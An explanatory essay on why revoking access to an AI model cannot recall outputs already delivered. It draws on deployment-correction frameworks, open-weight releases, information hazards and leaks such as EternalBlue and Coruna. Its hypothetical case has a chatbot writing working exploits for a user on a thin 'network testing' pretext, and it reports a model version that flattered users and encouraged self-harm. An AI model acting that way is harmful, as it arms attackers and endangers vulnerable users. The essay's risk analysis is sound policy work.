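# Why revoking access cannot recall dangerous AI outputs already delivered

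## What revoking access does and does not reach

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can close a single account, shut out a group of users, or switch the model off for everyone. Each of these is a form of revocation, which ends future access to the model. Companies and governments use revocation when they learn that someone has misused a model or come to think the model itself is too dangerous to offer.

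Revoking a user's access stops new outputs but does not remove text, code or data already delivered. The user can still copy, print or share that material, and the provider cannot control what happens to it. Whether this matters depends on the output. A holiday itinerary is harmless, but a banned user who keeps a working program for breaking into other people's computers may be dangerous for as long as any computers remain vulnerable to it.

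### A misuse case from request to use

Suppose Adrian has a paid account with a chatbot company, and a popular office file server has a software security flaw, known as a vulnerability. Code that takes advantage of a vulnerability is an exploit, and an update that removes the vulnerability is a patch. The server's maker published a patch a month ago, but many offices have not yet installed it.

On Monday morning Adrian asks the chatbot for an exploit, saying he is testing his employer's network. The model writes one, and he saves it to his laptop. On Wednesday he comes back for a companion program. On Thursday he asks how to avoid leaving traces, and the company's monitoring software flags the account. Nobody reviews the flag over the weekend, and on Saturday Adrian obtains a third program. A reviewer reads the conversations the following Monday and bans him that afternoon. Three weeks later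 Adrian runs the first program against a dental practice that never installed the patch, and it still works as well as it did on the day he got it.

| When | What happens | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| First Monday | Adrian asks for the exploit | Adrian, though the provider decides whether the request gets as far as the model |
| First Monday | The model answers | The provider, until the text leaves its servers |
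| First Monday | Adrian saves a copy | Adrian alone |
| Thursday | Monitoring software raises a warning | The provider |
| Thursday to second Monday | The warning waits for a reviewer | The provider |
| Second Monday | The reviewer bans the account | The provider |
| Three weeks later | Adrian runs the saved copy | Adrian, and the dental practice, which could have installed the patch |

The provider cut off Adrian's access four days after the first signal of misuse (the detection delay). By then he had obtained three harmful programs (his exposure before detection). The two measures are only loosely connected. If the reviewer had looked at the flag within a minute, Adrian would not have obtained the third program, but he would still have had the two he collected before there was any signal to review.

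The ban stops Adrian from getting a fourth program from the model, or asking it to repair the first one if the next server differs from what he expected. If he had left the exploit only in the chat window, he might also have lost it when his account closed.

Safeguards are often divided into *ex ante* (before the event) and *ex post* (after it). The event here should be the delivery of an output. If it were the break-in, the ban on Adrian would count as prevention because it came three weeks earlier, even though it had no effect on the break-in. An ex-ante control acts before an output reaches the user, as when the model refuses, the provider checks the customer's identity, or a classifier (a separate AI system that judges requests and outputs) blocks the answer. An ex-post control, such as a prosecution or a damages claim, acts after the output has arrived. Each output is delivered at its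 own time, so a single measure can be both. Adrian's ban was ex-post for the three programs he already had and ex-ante for every program he would have asked for next.

### The 2023 toolkit for restricting a model in use

In September 2023, O'Brien, Ee and Williams of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, set out what a developer could do after discovering that a model customers were already using was dangerous. *Deployment corrections* bases its outline on computer security, where teams prepare for an incident, monitor for it, respond, and review the response. It relates its proposal to a recent US Senate hearing at which the computer scientist Stuart Russell, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and Senator Richard Blumenthal had discussed ways to recall dangerous models from the market.

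"Recall" is a slightly misleading word for revoking access to a hosted model. A car maker that recalls a car gets it back into a workshop, but customers of a hosted model never had the model itself. They have its outputs, which they keep after their access is revoked.

O'Brien and colleagues described five levels of restriction, which a developer could combine. At the user level, the developer blocks particular people or groups, or blocks everyone who isn't on an approved list. Users who lose access either way keep every file they have already received.

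Frequency limits cap how many prompts a model accepts in a given time, or how many users or applications it may have. A limit that the developer imposes after an incident does not affect the outputs users already hold. One already in force before the incident is more useful because it reduces how many outputs users have received by then.

A developer can restrict a model's capabilities or features, for example by adding an output filter, shortening the stretch of text the model can consider at once, or retraining it to remove a skill. These changes don't affect outputs the model has already produced. Fine-tuned models are a partial exception. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model by training it further on their own examples, and O'Brien and colleagues pointed out that the developer can retract the fine-tuned version. This is possible because the version is stored on the developer's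 machines, even though the customer made it.

Use-case restrictions forbid certain applications, typically those where a failure could do serious harm, or stop the model from operating other tools such as a web browser. They also don't affect saved answers, so a customer who already has the model's plan for a forbidden project can keep following it.

The last level is full withdrawal, in which the developer takes the model off the market, powers down the hardware, or destroys the model and its associated data. By 2023, Microsoft had already pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta had pulled Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. A larger withdrawal came in June 2026, when Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced that the company was disabling two models for all customers three days after launch, as Stan (2026) reported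 in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Even destroying every server would not change a text file that someone had already saved.

None of the five levels reaches a copy on the user's own disk. Withdrawal does break customers' applications that send a request to the model each time someone uses them, which is why O'Brien and colleagues wanted hospitals, emergency services and similar organizations to have fallback systems ready. A fairly good test is that revocation reaches whatever still depends on the provider's servers. Adrian's exploit was a finished program that ran without consulting the model, so the ban did not disable it.

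O'Brien and colleagues acknowledged this limit in their 2023 framework. They imagined a user who had obtained a dangerous biological design. Disabling the account early might contain the incident, but not if the user had already circulated the design. The only option then was to prevent a repetition, for instance by restricting the model to a small approved group until the developer found a remedy. Because the potential damage is done once text has gone out, they also wanted filters to block the most dangerous text without waiting for a human decision. O'Brien's 2024 summary, also titled *Deployment corrections*, called the framework "not a silver bullet for managing AI risks."

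The framework also covered only models that the developer, or another company up the chain, offers through an interface and can therefore cut off. O'Brien and colleagues considered the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for models that anyone can download.

### Hosted models and downloadable weights

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns a request into an answer. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own computers, and users only send requests and receive answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights as a file, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately.

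*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluation then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, and users got answers from that one from then on. Later that year it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which the paper recorded as having more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could not have reversed that release in the same way, because it could stop offering the file but had no reliable means of preventing people from using and sharing the copies they had.

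In the open-weight case, the developer has delivered the whole model, so there is no access left to revoke. Someone with the weights is also in a much stronger position than Adrian, who has three programs and nobody to ask for help with them. They can get any answer the model is able to give, ask again next year, and retrain the model to remove its refusals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that the host of a closed model can roll out a fix to everyone at once, whereas the developer of an open one cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update. If someone stole the weights of a closed model, its developer would be in the same position, though the report found no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

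Short of publishing a model's weights, a company may offer the model only inside an app, let other programs send requests to it, or let customers fine-tune it on the company's servers. In each case, the company keeps the weights and can still revoke access. Thinking Machines publishes open-weight models and also runs a hosted fine-tuning service. Its paper *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes hosted fine-tuning as a stage at which the provider can still monitor use, keep safeguards in place and revoke access, and publishing weights as irreversible.

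"No access left to revoke" needs some qualification, because someone who has a model file may still be unable to use it. Solaiman (2025), in *Access Considerations for Generative AI Systems Beyond Release*, distinguishes availability from accessibility, because published weights may be useless to a person who lacks the computing power, a workable interface or the relevant skill. Websites that host the file can also take it down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this is a significant barrier to casual malicious users, although determined ones can find a copy stored or reposted elsewhere. People who run a large open model often rent the machines, and O'Brien and colleagues suggested in 2023 that cloud companies could detect harmful deployments of such models and shut them down.

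These obstacles probably stop a fair number of people, but the developer can't use them to cut off access. They don't stop someone who has the file, a powerful enough computer and the skill to run it.

People who disagree about whether to publish model weights largely agree that release is hard to reverse. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, a defence of open models, grants that they may be impossible to withdraw if someone discovers a dangerous capability only after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats release as irreversible, and places testing for worst-case misuse, including deliberate retraining for harm, before it. According to OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs*, hosted models attract US policymakers partly because access to them can be rescinded. The dispute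 is over how much the ability to revoke access matters compared with the benefits of openness.

### Information hazards

Exploits and weights are files, but some of what a model delivers can do harm even if no file survives. The usual term for this comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm." The definition covers only true information, so if a chatbot invents an exploit that does not work, the result is not an information hazard in Bostrom's sense.

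Bostrom classified these hazards partly by the form in which the information travels. A school quiz illustrates three of these forms. In a data hazard, the danger lies in specific details, as when a pupil gets hold of the answer sheet. In an idea hazard, a general idea is enough, even without the details. A pupil who hears that the teacher reuses old questions has no answers yet, but knows how to get them. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to information that was already public, for example by mentioning that the old quizzes have been on a library shelf for years.

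Adrian's exploit is the same kind of hazard as the answer sheet. If the model had only explained what kind of mistake the server's makers had made, that would have been an idea hazard, because a good programmer might have worked out the rest. The vulnerability was already public, since the maker had published a patch for it. But many vulnerabilities are public, and a model that picked out the one most offices had neglected would have created an attention hazard without revealing anything new. Bostrom reasons that an adversary has to search through a vast number of possible ways to do harm, so narrowing the search already helps them.

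Trying to suppress information can draw more attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, Peter Wright's "rather dull" book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. People who notice an effort to conceal something may conclude that it is worth having. An AI company faces a small version of this problem whenever it publicly explains why it banned a user, because a more exact description of what the user obtained gives more help to the next person looking for it.

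## Why copies and knowledge cannot be taken back

Suppose Adrian regrets what he did and agrees to delete his three programs. He wipes his laptop but forgets that his backup software has already copied them to his cloud storage. He also remembers roughly how the exploit worked, so he could describe it to a better programmer. The friend he boasted to never saw any code, but now knows that a chatbot will write a working exploit for that file server and so has a reason to ask for one.

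Any one of three facts would defeat a recall: copies are easy to make and hide, readers remember what they have learned, and merely knowing that something can be done makes it easier to do. Deletion addresses only the copies, and it does not reliably remove them all.

### The arithmetic of deletion

Suppose a file has *n* copies, and someone trying to delete them all has probability *q* of deleting each one, independently of the rest. Their probability of success is *q*^*n*.

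| Copies | Chance of deleting all, at 95% per copy | Chance of deleting all, at 99% per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% |

Deleting copies with a 95% success rate leaves an average of one in 20, and anyone who finds a single remaining copy can make more. To have even a 50% chance of deleting all of 100 copies, a person would need to succeed with each one 99.3% of the time.

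In practice, deletions are rarely independent. When a single decision by a website removes many copies, the chance of deleting every copy is much higher than the table suggests. Hidden copies greatly reduce that chance. Suppose 19 of 20 copies are on websites that always comply with a request and the other is on a memory stick in a drawer. The average chance of deletion is still 95%, but the chance of deleting all 20 is zero.

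Even copies that people make in public can be hard to count. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share projects, a user can press a button to make a linked copy of a project, called a fork. *The Software Heritage Open Science Ecosystem* (2023) describes a check that found that researchers who count only forks registered in this way could miss between 3.8% and 16% of all forks. Those were ordinary projects whose owners had no reason to hide. If each of 100 copies had a 3.8% chance of being unregistered, there would be only a 2% chance that all of them were registered.

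### The Claude Code leak and other takedowns

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming assistant, Claude Code, in an update. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the leak included nearly 2,000 files, and people had copied it across GitHub within hours. The company blamed human error in packaging the release.

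The leaked code was commercially sensitive but not a weapon. It is still a good test of whether leaked material can be recalled, because the conditions were favorable. The owner found out quickly and had lawyers, and many of the copies were on one American website with an established procedure for handling takedown notices, which copyright owners can send under US law to ask a site to remove infringing material.

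GitHub's response shows how much deletions can depend on one another. The site disabled a whole network of about 8,100 repositories (project folders) because the network had more than 100 members and Anthropic had claimed that most of the forks infringed as much as the original (PiunikaWeb, 2026). A year earlier, GitHub had done the same to a network of 438 repositories after another Anthropic notice (GitHub, 2025). If one decision covers all 438 copies and has a 95% chance of favoring the owner, the chance of removing them all is 95%. If each copy required a separate, independent decision with the same odds, the chance of removing them all would be less than one in a billion.

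The drawback of deleting in bulk is that it catches the wrong people. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, reported that many of the disabled repositories were legitimate forks of a project Anthropic had itself made public. Within hours the company narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks, about 1% of what GitHub had disabled. (The 8,100 in the title is better read as a count of repositories. GitHub received only 2,661 such notices in the whole of 2025, affecting 47,288 repositories.)

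By then there was a version the notices did not cover. A Korean developer named Sigrid Jin had used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to rewrite the core of the program overnight in a different programming language. The result, Claw-Code, collected about 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub and was still there when Jenkins wrote at the end of April. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, found that Anthropic's campaign had reached direct copies but not AI-written rewrites, which persisted on decentralized platforms outside US jurisdiction. The review concluded that large-scale exposure of code becomes "effectively irreversible" once anyone can rewrite it overnight. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one episode, though it is hard to see what Anthropic could have done about Claw-Code in the time it had.

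Copyright may be even less useful against a chatbot's outputs, because it requires a human author. *Vibe Coding* pointed out that Anthropic might struggle to enforce it even for Claude Code, which was largely written by AI. An exploit written entirely by a model may have no owner entitled to send a takedown notice, so its removal would depend on each website's rules against malicious code. Even after a successful notice, GitHub restores the material within 10 to 14 days if the user who posted it objects, unless the complainant goes to court.

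The reports on Claude Code count disabled repositories, not surviving copies, so they give no value for *q*. *Beyond Takedown* (Bae and Yagemann, 2026) measured survival directly for malicious packages written in the programming language Go, which attackers had posted on GitHub disguised as legitimate ones. Programmers usually fetch Go packages through a public cache, which keeps its own copies so that a program will still build if the original disappears. In June 2025, Bae and Yagemann found that 74 of the malicious packages had vanished from GitHub, but the cache still supplied all of them a month later.

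In July, the researchers were able to fetch from the cache at least 1,577 (99.4%) of a wider set of 1,586 packages that were missing from GitHub by August. This is weaker evidence, because some of those packages may still have been on GitHub in July. After the researchers reported their findings, the Google team responsible for Go dealt with 1,377 malicious versions in the cache. Deleting the originals had mostly made the problem harder to see, but the cached copies could be removed once someone told the operator about them.

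A small leak can be just as hard to undo. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, studied the names of software packages that don't exist but that AI models recommend anyway. An attacker can register such a name, put malicious code under it, and wait for programmers to follow the model's advice. Churilov sent his list of names privately to two security teams, then published it by mistake the next day. He noticed almost three months later. By the time he had removed it from the project's full history, in November 2026, people had downloaded the archived version 20 times and a stranger's public fork still contained a copy. He now treats the list as permanently public.

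Churilov then checked whether the leak had done any harm. Over about six months, someone registered 1 of the 104 leaked names and 24 of 2,178 similar names that had never leaked, or roughly 1% of each group. This is mildly reassuring evidence that an irreversible leak is not always disastrous, although the comparison was too small to detect a rise from 1% to anything less than about 10%.

Removing some of the copies can also be worthwhile. Suppose a file could be in any of 1,000 places, and a searcher tries them in random order. The searcher needs about 10 tries on average to find one of 100 copies, but about 167 if only five are left. Many casual searchers would give up before then, though the benefit ends once somebody posts a link to one of the five.

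### What people keep after the files are gone

Even if Anthropic had deleted every copy of its source code, its competitors would still have known what was in it. According to Axios, the files included switches for dozens of features that the company had apparently finished but not released, such as an assistant that keeps working while the user is idle. An engineer at a rival company could read about that feature once and not need the file again.

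Engineers cannot unlearn what they have read, and software companies have long had to plan around this. A firm that wants to imitate another's program without infringing copyright may have one group of engineers study it and a separate group write the new version. Jenkins mentions IBM developers who worked physically apart in this way.

People remember ideas better than details. Nobody memorizes 500,000 lines of code, so deleting copies protects better against what Bostrom called data hazards, where the specific details are dangerous, than against idea hazards, where the general idea is dangerous even without them. But AI has made a rough memory more useful, because someone who remembers only how a program is organized can ask a coding model to supply the rest.

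People who never saw a dangerous output can still benefit from learning that something is possible. Bostrom observed that merely demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that someone else will succeed in building one. Once developers know that a solution exists, they have less reason to worry that years of work will lead nowhere. Warnings can have a similar effect. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) notes that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a biological weapons program.

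Knowing how to do something does not always make a person able to do it. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that even with perfect knowledge, only something like a large state could build a nuclear weapon, whereas one person could exploit a flaw in a bank's software. Biological weapons fall in between, since they also require money, equipment and practical skills that scientists seldom write down. The knowledge a reader retains is therefore most dangerous when using it requires little else, as is often the case with software.

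### The value of waiting

A holder who keeps an output private can still release it next month, but can't make it private again after releasing it. This gives waiting an advantage that is easy to quantify.

Suppose a research group has built a tool that would bring a benefit of 8 if released. There is a 10% chance that the tool is dangerous, in which case releasing it would also cause a loss of 50. Releasing it now is worth 8 − (0.1 × 50) = 3 on average, while never releasing it is worth 0. A group that had to choose between these two options today should therefore release the tool.

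Now suppose the group can first spend a month testing, at a loss of 1, and find out for certain whether the tool is dangerous. If it is safe, they release it and gain the 8; otherwise they withhold it and lose only the 1. The expected value of testing first is (0.9 × 8) − 1 = 6.2, about twice that of releasing at once.

| Choice | If the tool is safe (90%) | If it is dangerous (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
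| Release now, with no recall | 8 | −42 | 3 |
| Test first, then decide | 7 | −1 | 6.2 |
| Release now, with a free and perfect recall | 8 | 0 | 7.2 |

The last row shows how much the decision depends on irreversibility. If the group could undo a dangerous release at no cost and before any harm, it should release the tool immediately, because it would learn the truth anyway and save the cost of the test. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value, and holding back the tool has that value here only because a release cannot be undone.

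A recall that sometimes works falls between these cases. If any surviving copy is enough to cause the full loss, releasing now is better than testing first only if the recall succeeds more than about 76% of the time. With 20 copies in circulation and a 95% chance of deleting each, the recall succeeds 36% of the time. Releasing now is then worth about 4.5, so the group should still test first.

Waiting is worthwhile only if somebody learns something in the meantime. A group that gave up 1 to wait, ran no tests and then released the tool anyway would end up with 2, less than the 3 it could have had at the start. In this example, testing is worthwhile only if it reduces the value by less than 4.2. Lewis and colleagues made the general point, without the arithmetic, that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution and that information that reduces it is very valuable.

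### One publisher is enough

The research group could wait because nobody else had the tool. Suppose instead that five groups have it, and each has a 10% chance of deciding to publish. The chance that all five keep quiet is 0.9^5, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one publishes. With ten groups, that chance rises to 65%. The calculation for deleting copies has the same form, because a single surviving copy is enough to make a recall fail, just as a single publication is enough to reveal a secret.

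Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem the unilateralist's curse. Everyone in their model is well-meaning. Each person estimates, with some random error, whether an action would do more good than harm, and acts if the estimate is positive. The person with the most optimistic estimate therefore determines whether the action happens, however sensible the group is on average. In one of their examples, the action's net harm equals the typical size of an error. Any one person has about a 16% chance of mistaking the action for a good idea, but among four people the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

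Their historical example of a change of heart is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realized in 1939 that splitting uranium could cause a very powerful explosion. He decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he came to think the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. His case suggests that the risk of disclosure grows with time as well as with the number of people who know. Someone with a 10% chance each year of changing their mind has a 41% chance of doing so within five years.

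Bostrom and colleagues proposed that people in this position should become less willing to act alone. They can discuss the question with the other holders, although discussion may itself spread the dangerous information. They can also require a higher estimate before acting, without talking to anyone. In one version of the model, a person deciding alone should act on any estimate above zero, each of two people should require an estimate above 0.54, and each of four should require an estimate above 1, where 1 is the typical size of an error.

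The model treats people's errors as independent, which is an important limitation. Scientists who have read the same papers are likely to make the same mistakes, and then extra holders add less risk than the formula implies. The curse can also work in reverse. If any member of a group can block something, the most pessimistic member decides, and useful things may never happen. The curse is severe for publication, which cannot be undone, but Bostrom and colleagues thought it also existed in a milder form for reversible actions, where somebody can undo the mistake with some effort.

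An AI provider has less control than a research group over how many people have dangerous information. If a model gives the same dangerous answer to 50 customers, each can decide separately what to do with it, and some may intend harm.

### Three publication decisions in biology

Lewis and colleagues described three cases in which biologists faced these choices. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations published a paper about a modified mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and critics feared that someone might use the same approach to make smallpox resistant to its vaccine.

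The Australian government judged publication safer, largely because another laboratory might otherwise create something similar by accident. Opponents thought the information could only endanger people. Researchers at the same institution argued that the result had been predictable and that nobody should have done the experiment. Others said the paper had helped security by showing that a vaccine alone was not enough, which encouraged work on drugs against smallpox. Lewis and colleagues thought publishing this work required a strong justification, because the worst outcome was a threat to civilization.

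The second case began in September 2011, when the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious in a mammal. Another team, led by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, reached the same general conclusion by a different method. A US government advisory board recommended that the journals not publish the two papers. Supporters of publication replied that people monitoring bird flu needed to know which mutations to look for. Both papers came out in 2012.

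The advisory board had only poor options. According to *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, a US directive of 1985 allowed either open publication or classification as a state secret, with nothing in between unless the government invoked export controls. Classification was impractical because the scientists had done the work in unclassified laboratories. Faced with this choice, journals have almost always published such papers in full. In any case, the board could have withheld only the details, because a conference audience already knew that the result was possible.

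Secrecy went further in the third case. In 2013, scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most closely controlled poisons, and said that existing antitoxins did not work against it. To avoid helping a poisoner, they asked to publish without the toxin's genetic sequence, and the journal agreed on the grounds that there was no treatment. But without the sequence or the toxin, few other groups could study it or work on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained the bacterium that makes the toxin, they found that, contrary to the original report, the toxin resembled known types and an existing antitoxin neutralized it.

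This is a serious counterexample to the idea that withholding information is always the safe choice. The journal withheld the sequence because it believed there was no antitoxin, which made it harder for anyone to discover that there was one. The other laboratories' results appeared in print only in 2016. Lewis and colleagues inferred the delay from the small number of groups able to work on the toxin and did not measure it, but the inference is reasonable. In the meantime, doctors treating a victim might have wrongly believed they had no antitoxin to give.

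In the earlier example, the scientists incurred the drawbacks of waiting while making the test difficult to run. Sharing the bacterium with other laboratories corrected their mistake, but nobody could have withdrawn the sequence after publication if it had turned out to be as dangerous as they feared. So the case supports giving more qualified people access during the wait rather than publishing everything. Lewis and colleagues suggested doing this by checking who gets access to sensitive information. For this toxin, they leaned towards at least limited disclosure because the worst outcome was a terrorist weapon that would be hard to use on a large scale.

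### Suppressing information after it is out

Lewis and colleagues warned that a public row over whether a scientific paper should have been published can draw more attention to it, much as the ban on *Spycatcher* did for that book. Such a row also shows hostile readers which methods experts fear most, and it rewards researchers who want attention or citations.

Takedown notices have some of the same effect. GitHub publishes the notices it acts on, with personal information removed, so anyone can look up what a company wanted deleted. Claw-Code may be an example of suppression backfiring before it had properly begun, since Jin rewrote the code overnight after a panic about what Anthropic would do. But the leak was already famous by then, and somebody might have rewritten the code anyway.

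Discussing a danger can spread it. In *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, Esvelt (2018) examined a paper describing how researchers had assembled horsepox, a harmless relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA they ordered commercially. Specialists already knew this was feasible, but most other people did not until news articles about the controversy explained what the work implied. Following his own advice, Esvelt gave no references when he wrote that details of far worse hazards were easy to find online.

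Esvelt thought the horsepox team could have had most of the benefits at less risk if they had consulted other experts first. For instance, they might have reported how well the virus worked as a vaccine without mentioning where it came from. He therefore wanted scientists in the riskiest fields to submit their plans for confidential review before starting an experiment, while there were no results to suppress.

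## What happened after exploit code leaked

Leaked exploits provide more direct evidence of harm than the biologists' debate, which was about what might follow from publication. Attackers have reused several leaked exploits within weeks, and security companies have counted the attacks. The best-known case is EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed and then lost control of.

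### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue exploited a vulnerability in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. It let an attacker run programs on someone else's computer without knowing a password or persuading anyone to click on a link. The NSA knew about the vulnerability for several years but did not tell Microsoft, because it wanted to keep using the exploit. According to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*, the agency used it for five years, and a former official described the intelligence it brought in as "unreal."

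In August 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers announced that it had the NSA's tools and would auction them. As proof, it published a few older tools for breaking into firewalls. The group first asked for 1 million bitcoins and later offered to release the tools to everyone if the public collectively raised 10,000, according to Rapid7's *The Shadow Brokers Leaked Exploits Explained*. It never received the amount it wanted, and in January 2017 it published screenshots listing the Windows tools it held. The researcher Gianpaolo Russo interprets the screenshots as a warning to the NSA that any vulnerability on the list could become public at any time.

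The NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, according to a Washington Post account quoted in Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*. Microsoft cancelled its monthly update in February and published a patch on March 14. On April 14 the Shadow Brokers released EternalBlue along with many other tools.

For about a day, Microsoft appeared unprepared. Emptywheel (2017) recorded at the time that the company said only reporters had contacted it about the released material. By the next morning, Fortune (2017) reported, Microsoft had announced that the vulnerabilities were already patched. Both statements could be true if the NSA had told Microsoft about the vulnerabilities without mentioning the stolen files.

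A week after the leak, the security company Check Point saw the first large wave of attacks in its customers' network traffic. The attackers were probably installing DoublePulsar, another of the leaked NSA tools, which gives an intruder a hidden way back into a computer. Check Point Research's *Brokers in the Shadows* (2017) reports that more than 400,000 computers in about 150 countries had DoublePulsar before the attack that made EternalBlue famous.

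That attack, WannaCry, began on May 12. It was ransomware, which encrypts a computer's files and demands payment to unlock them, in this case $300 to $600 in bitcoin. It was also a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, so the attackers did not have to choose their victims. WannaCry used EternalBlue to break into computers and infected more than 300,000 of them in four days. Estimates of the losses run as high as $4 billion.

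A few days later, Derek Manky of the security company Fortinet said WannaCry was probably the worst that would come of the leaked tools, calling it "a high-water mark" (Fortune, 2017). Six weeks afterwards, NotPetya, malware that also spread with EternalBlue, hit banks, ministries, newspapers and electricity companies in Ukraine and reached France, Germany, the United States and other countries. The White House later put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

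| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the patch | Days since the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 14 | Microsoft publishes the patch | 0 | |
| April 14 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 | 0 |
| April 21 | Check Point sees the first large wave of attacks | 38 | 7 |
| May 12 | WannaCry begins | 59 | 28 |
| May 18 | EternalRocks, a worm built from seven of the leaked tools, appears | 65 | 34 |
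| June 27 | NotPetya begins | 105 | 74 |

Other criminals used the exploit less conspicuously, to generate cryptocurrency on victims' computers. Adylkuzz was an early example, and by 2019 most of the malware using EternalBlue, apart from WannaCry, did the same. Trend Micro's *Putting the Eternal in EternalBlue* found that WannaCry was still detected more often that year than all other ransomware families combined. This probably overstates how much new harm it was doing, because a worm keeps attacking other computers until somebody cleans the infected one, and each blocked attack can count as a detection.

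In February 2022, nearly five years after the patch, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the vulnerability behind EternalBlue to its list of those attackers are known to exploit. It set an August deadline for fixing it, according to Intruder's *CVE-2017-0144*, which also lists several medical devices among the affected products. The listing doesn't show how many attacks were still happening, but CISA evidently thought some computers still needed the patch.

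### Why the patch did not prevent the damage

WannaCry's victims had 59 days to install the patch before the attack. The patch came out before the exploit code leaked. Some later accounts, including Trend Micro's, reverse that order, which would make the damage easier to understand.

A patch protects a computer only after it is installed. In April 2017, Rapid7 thought most home users had probably received this one automatically. Large organizations are slower because an update may interrupt their work and has to reach computers in many offices. Trend Micro pointed out that the vulnerable part of Windows was also in hospital machinery, printers and storage devices, which an administrator may not think of as computers.

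Even an organization that installs most of its updates can be exposed to a worm. If an office has 200 computers and each independently has a 98% chance of having the patch, the probability that all 200 have it is less than 2%, and a worm can get in through a single unpatched computer. Once inside, NotPetya could do more damage than WannaCry because it also stole passwords from infected computers and used them to enter others on the same network, including ones with the patch.

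Administrators also had little reason to treat the March update as more urgent than any other. According to the Washington Post, one critic thought a senior official should have told the world, "This one is very serious, and we need to protect ourselves." But such a warning would have been what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, because it would have led hostile programmers to examine the same patch.

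The critic was probably right. Russo thinks the patch effectively disclosed the vulnerability, since a skilled programmer can compare the software before and after an update to see what changed. The NSA also knew by then that thieves had the exploit and had threatened to release it. Silence after March 14 therefore hid little from capable attackers, and it left everyone else without an explanation of why they should install the patch quickly.

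A finished exploit seems to have made a considerable difference to the attacks, even though the vulnerability was already public. The vulnerability had been known since March 14, but the first large wave that Check Point recorded came five weeks later, once anyone could download a working exploit. Some attackers may have worked out the vulnerability for themselves before then without attracting attention.

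The patch was still useful. Without it, every home computer running a vulnerable version of Windows would have been open to attack on the day of the leak. Rapid7 called the situation "not as dire as it originally seemed" because patches existed. It also warned that criminals would soon adopt the tools, and that three of the other leaked exploits would keep working on old systems that no longer received updates.

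The same sequence still occurs. Microsoft patched a vulnerability in its antivirus program on April 14, 2026. On June 30, *Windows Defender 'BlueHammer' vulnerability now exploited as part of malware campaigns* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that CISA was warning of attacks that used the vulnerability.

### Coruna's private journey

Unlike EternalBlue, which became public all at once, the iPhone exploit kit Coruna changed hands privately for at least a year before most people had heard of it. An exploit kit combines several exploits with a program that checks a visitor's device and chooses one that fits. Someone with a vulnerable iPhone can be attacked just by opening a web page that hosts the kit.

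Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traced an iPhone exploit kit through three users. In February 2025 Google's researchers captured parts of it while a surveillance company's customer was using it. That summer they found the same exploits on Ukrainian websites, where a suspected Russian espionage group was using them against selected visitors. By the end of the year the kit was on many fake Chinese financial websites, whose operators tried it on any visitor with an iPhone. The full kit contained 23 exploits for iOS versions released between 2019 and 2023.

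The last of these groups wanted money. Its version searched victims' phones for cryptocurrency wallets and phrases such as "bank account." *Cybercriminals are increasingly infecting regular people with spyware* (Smalley, 2026) reports that criminals used Coruna to steal cryptocurrency from more than 42,000 devices.

Google did not establish how the kit moved from one group to the next, though it suspected a market in second-hand exploits. The evidence that the kit started with an American defense contractor is fairly strong. According to Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026), two former employees of L3Harris told TechCrunch that the company's Trenchant division had built at least part of Coruna. Peter Williams, a former Trenchant executive, pleaded guilty to stealing and selling exploits and received a seven-year sentence in February 2026. VPNCentral's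 *Coruna iPhone exploit kit tied to Russian spies* reports that, according to the US Treasury, the Russian broker who bought from Williams acquired at least eight stolen tools and sold them to at least one unauthorized user.

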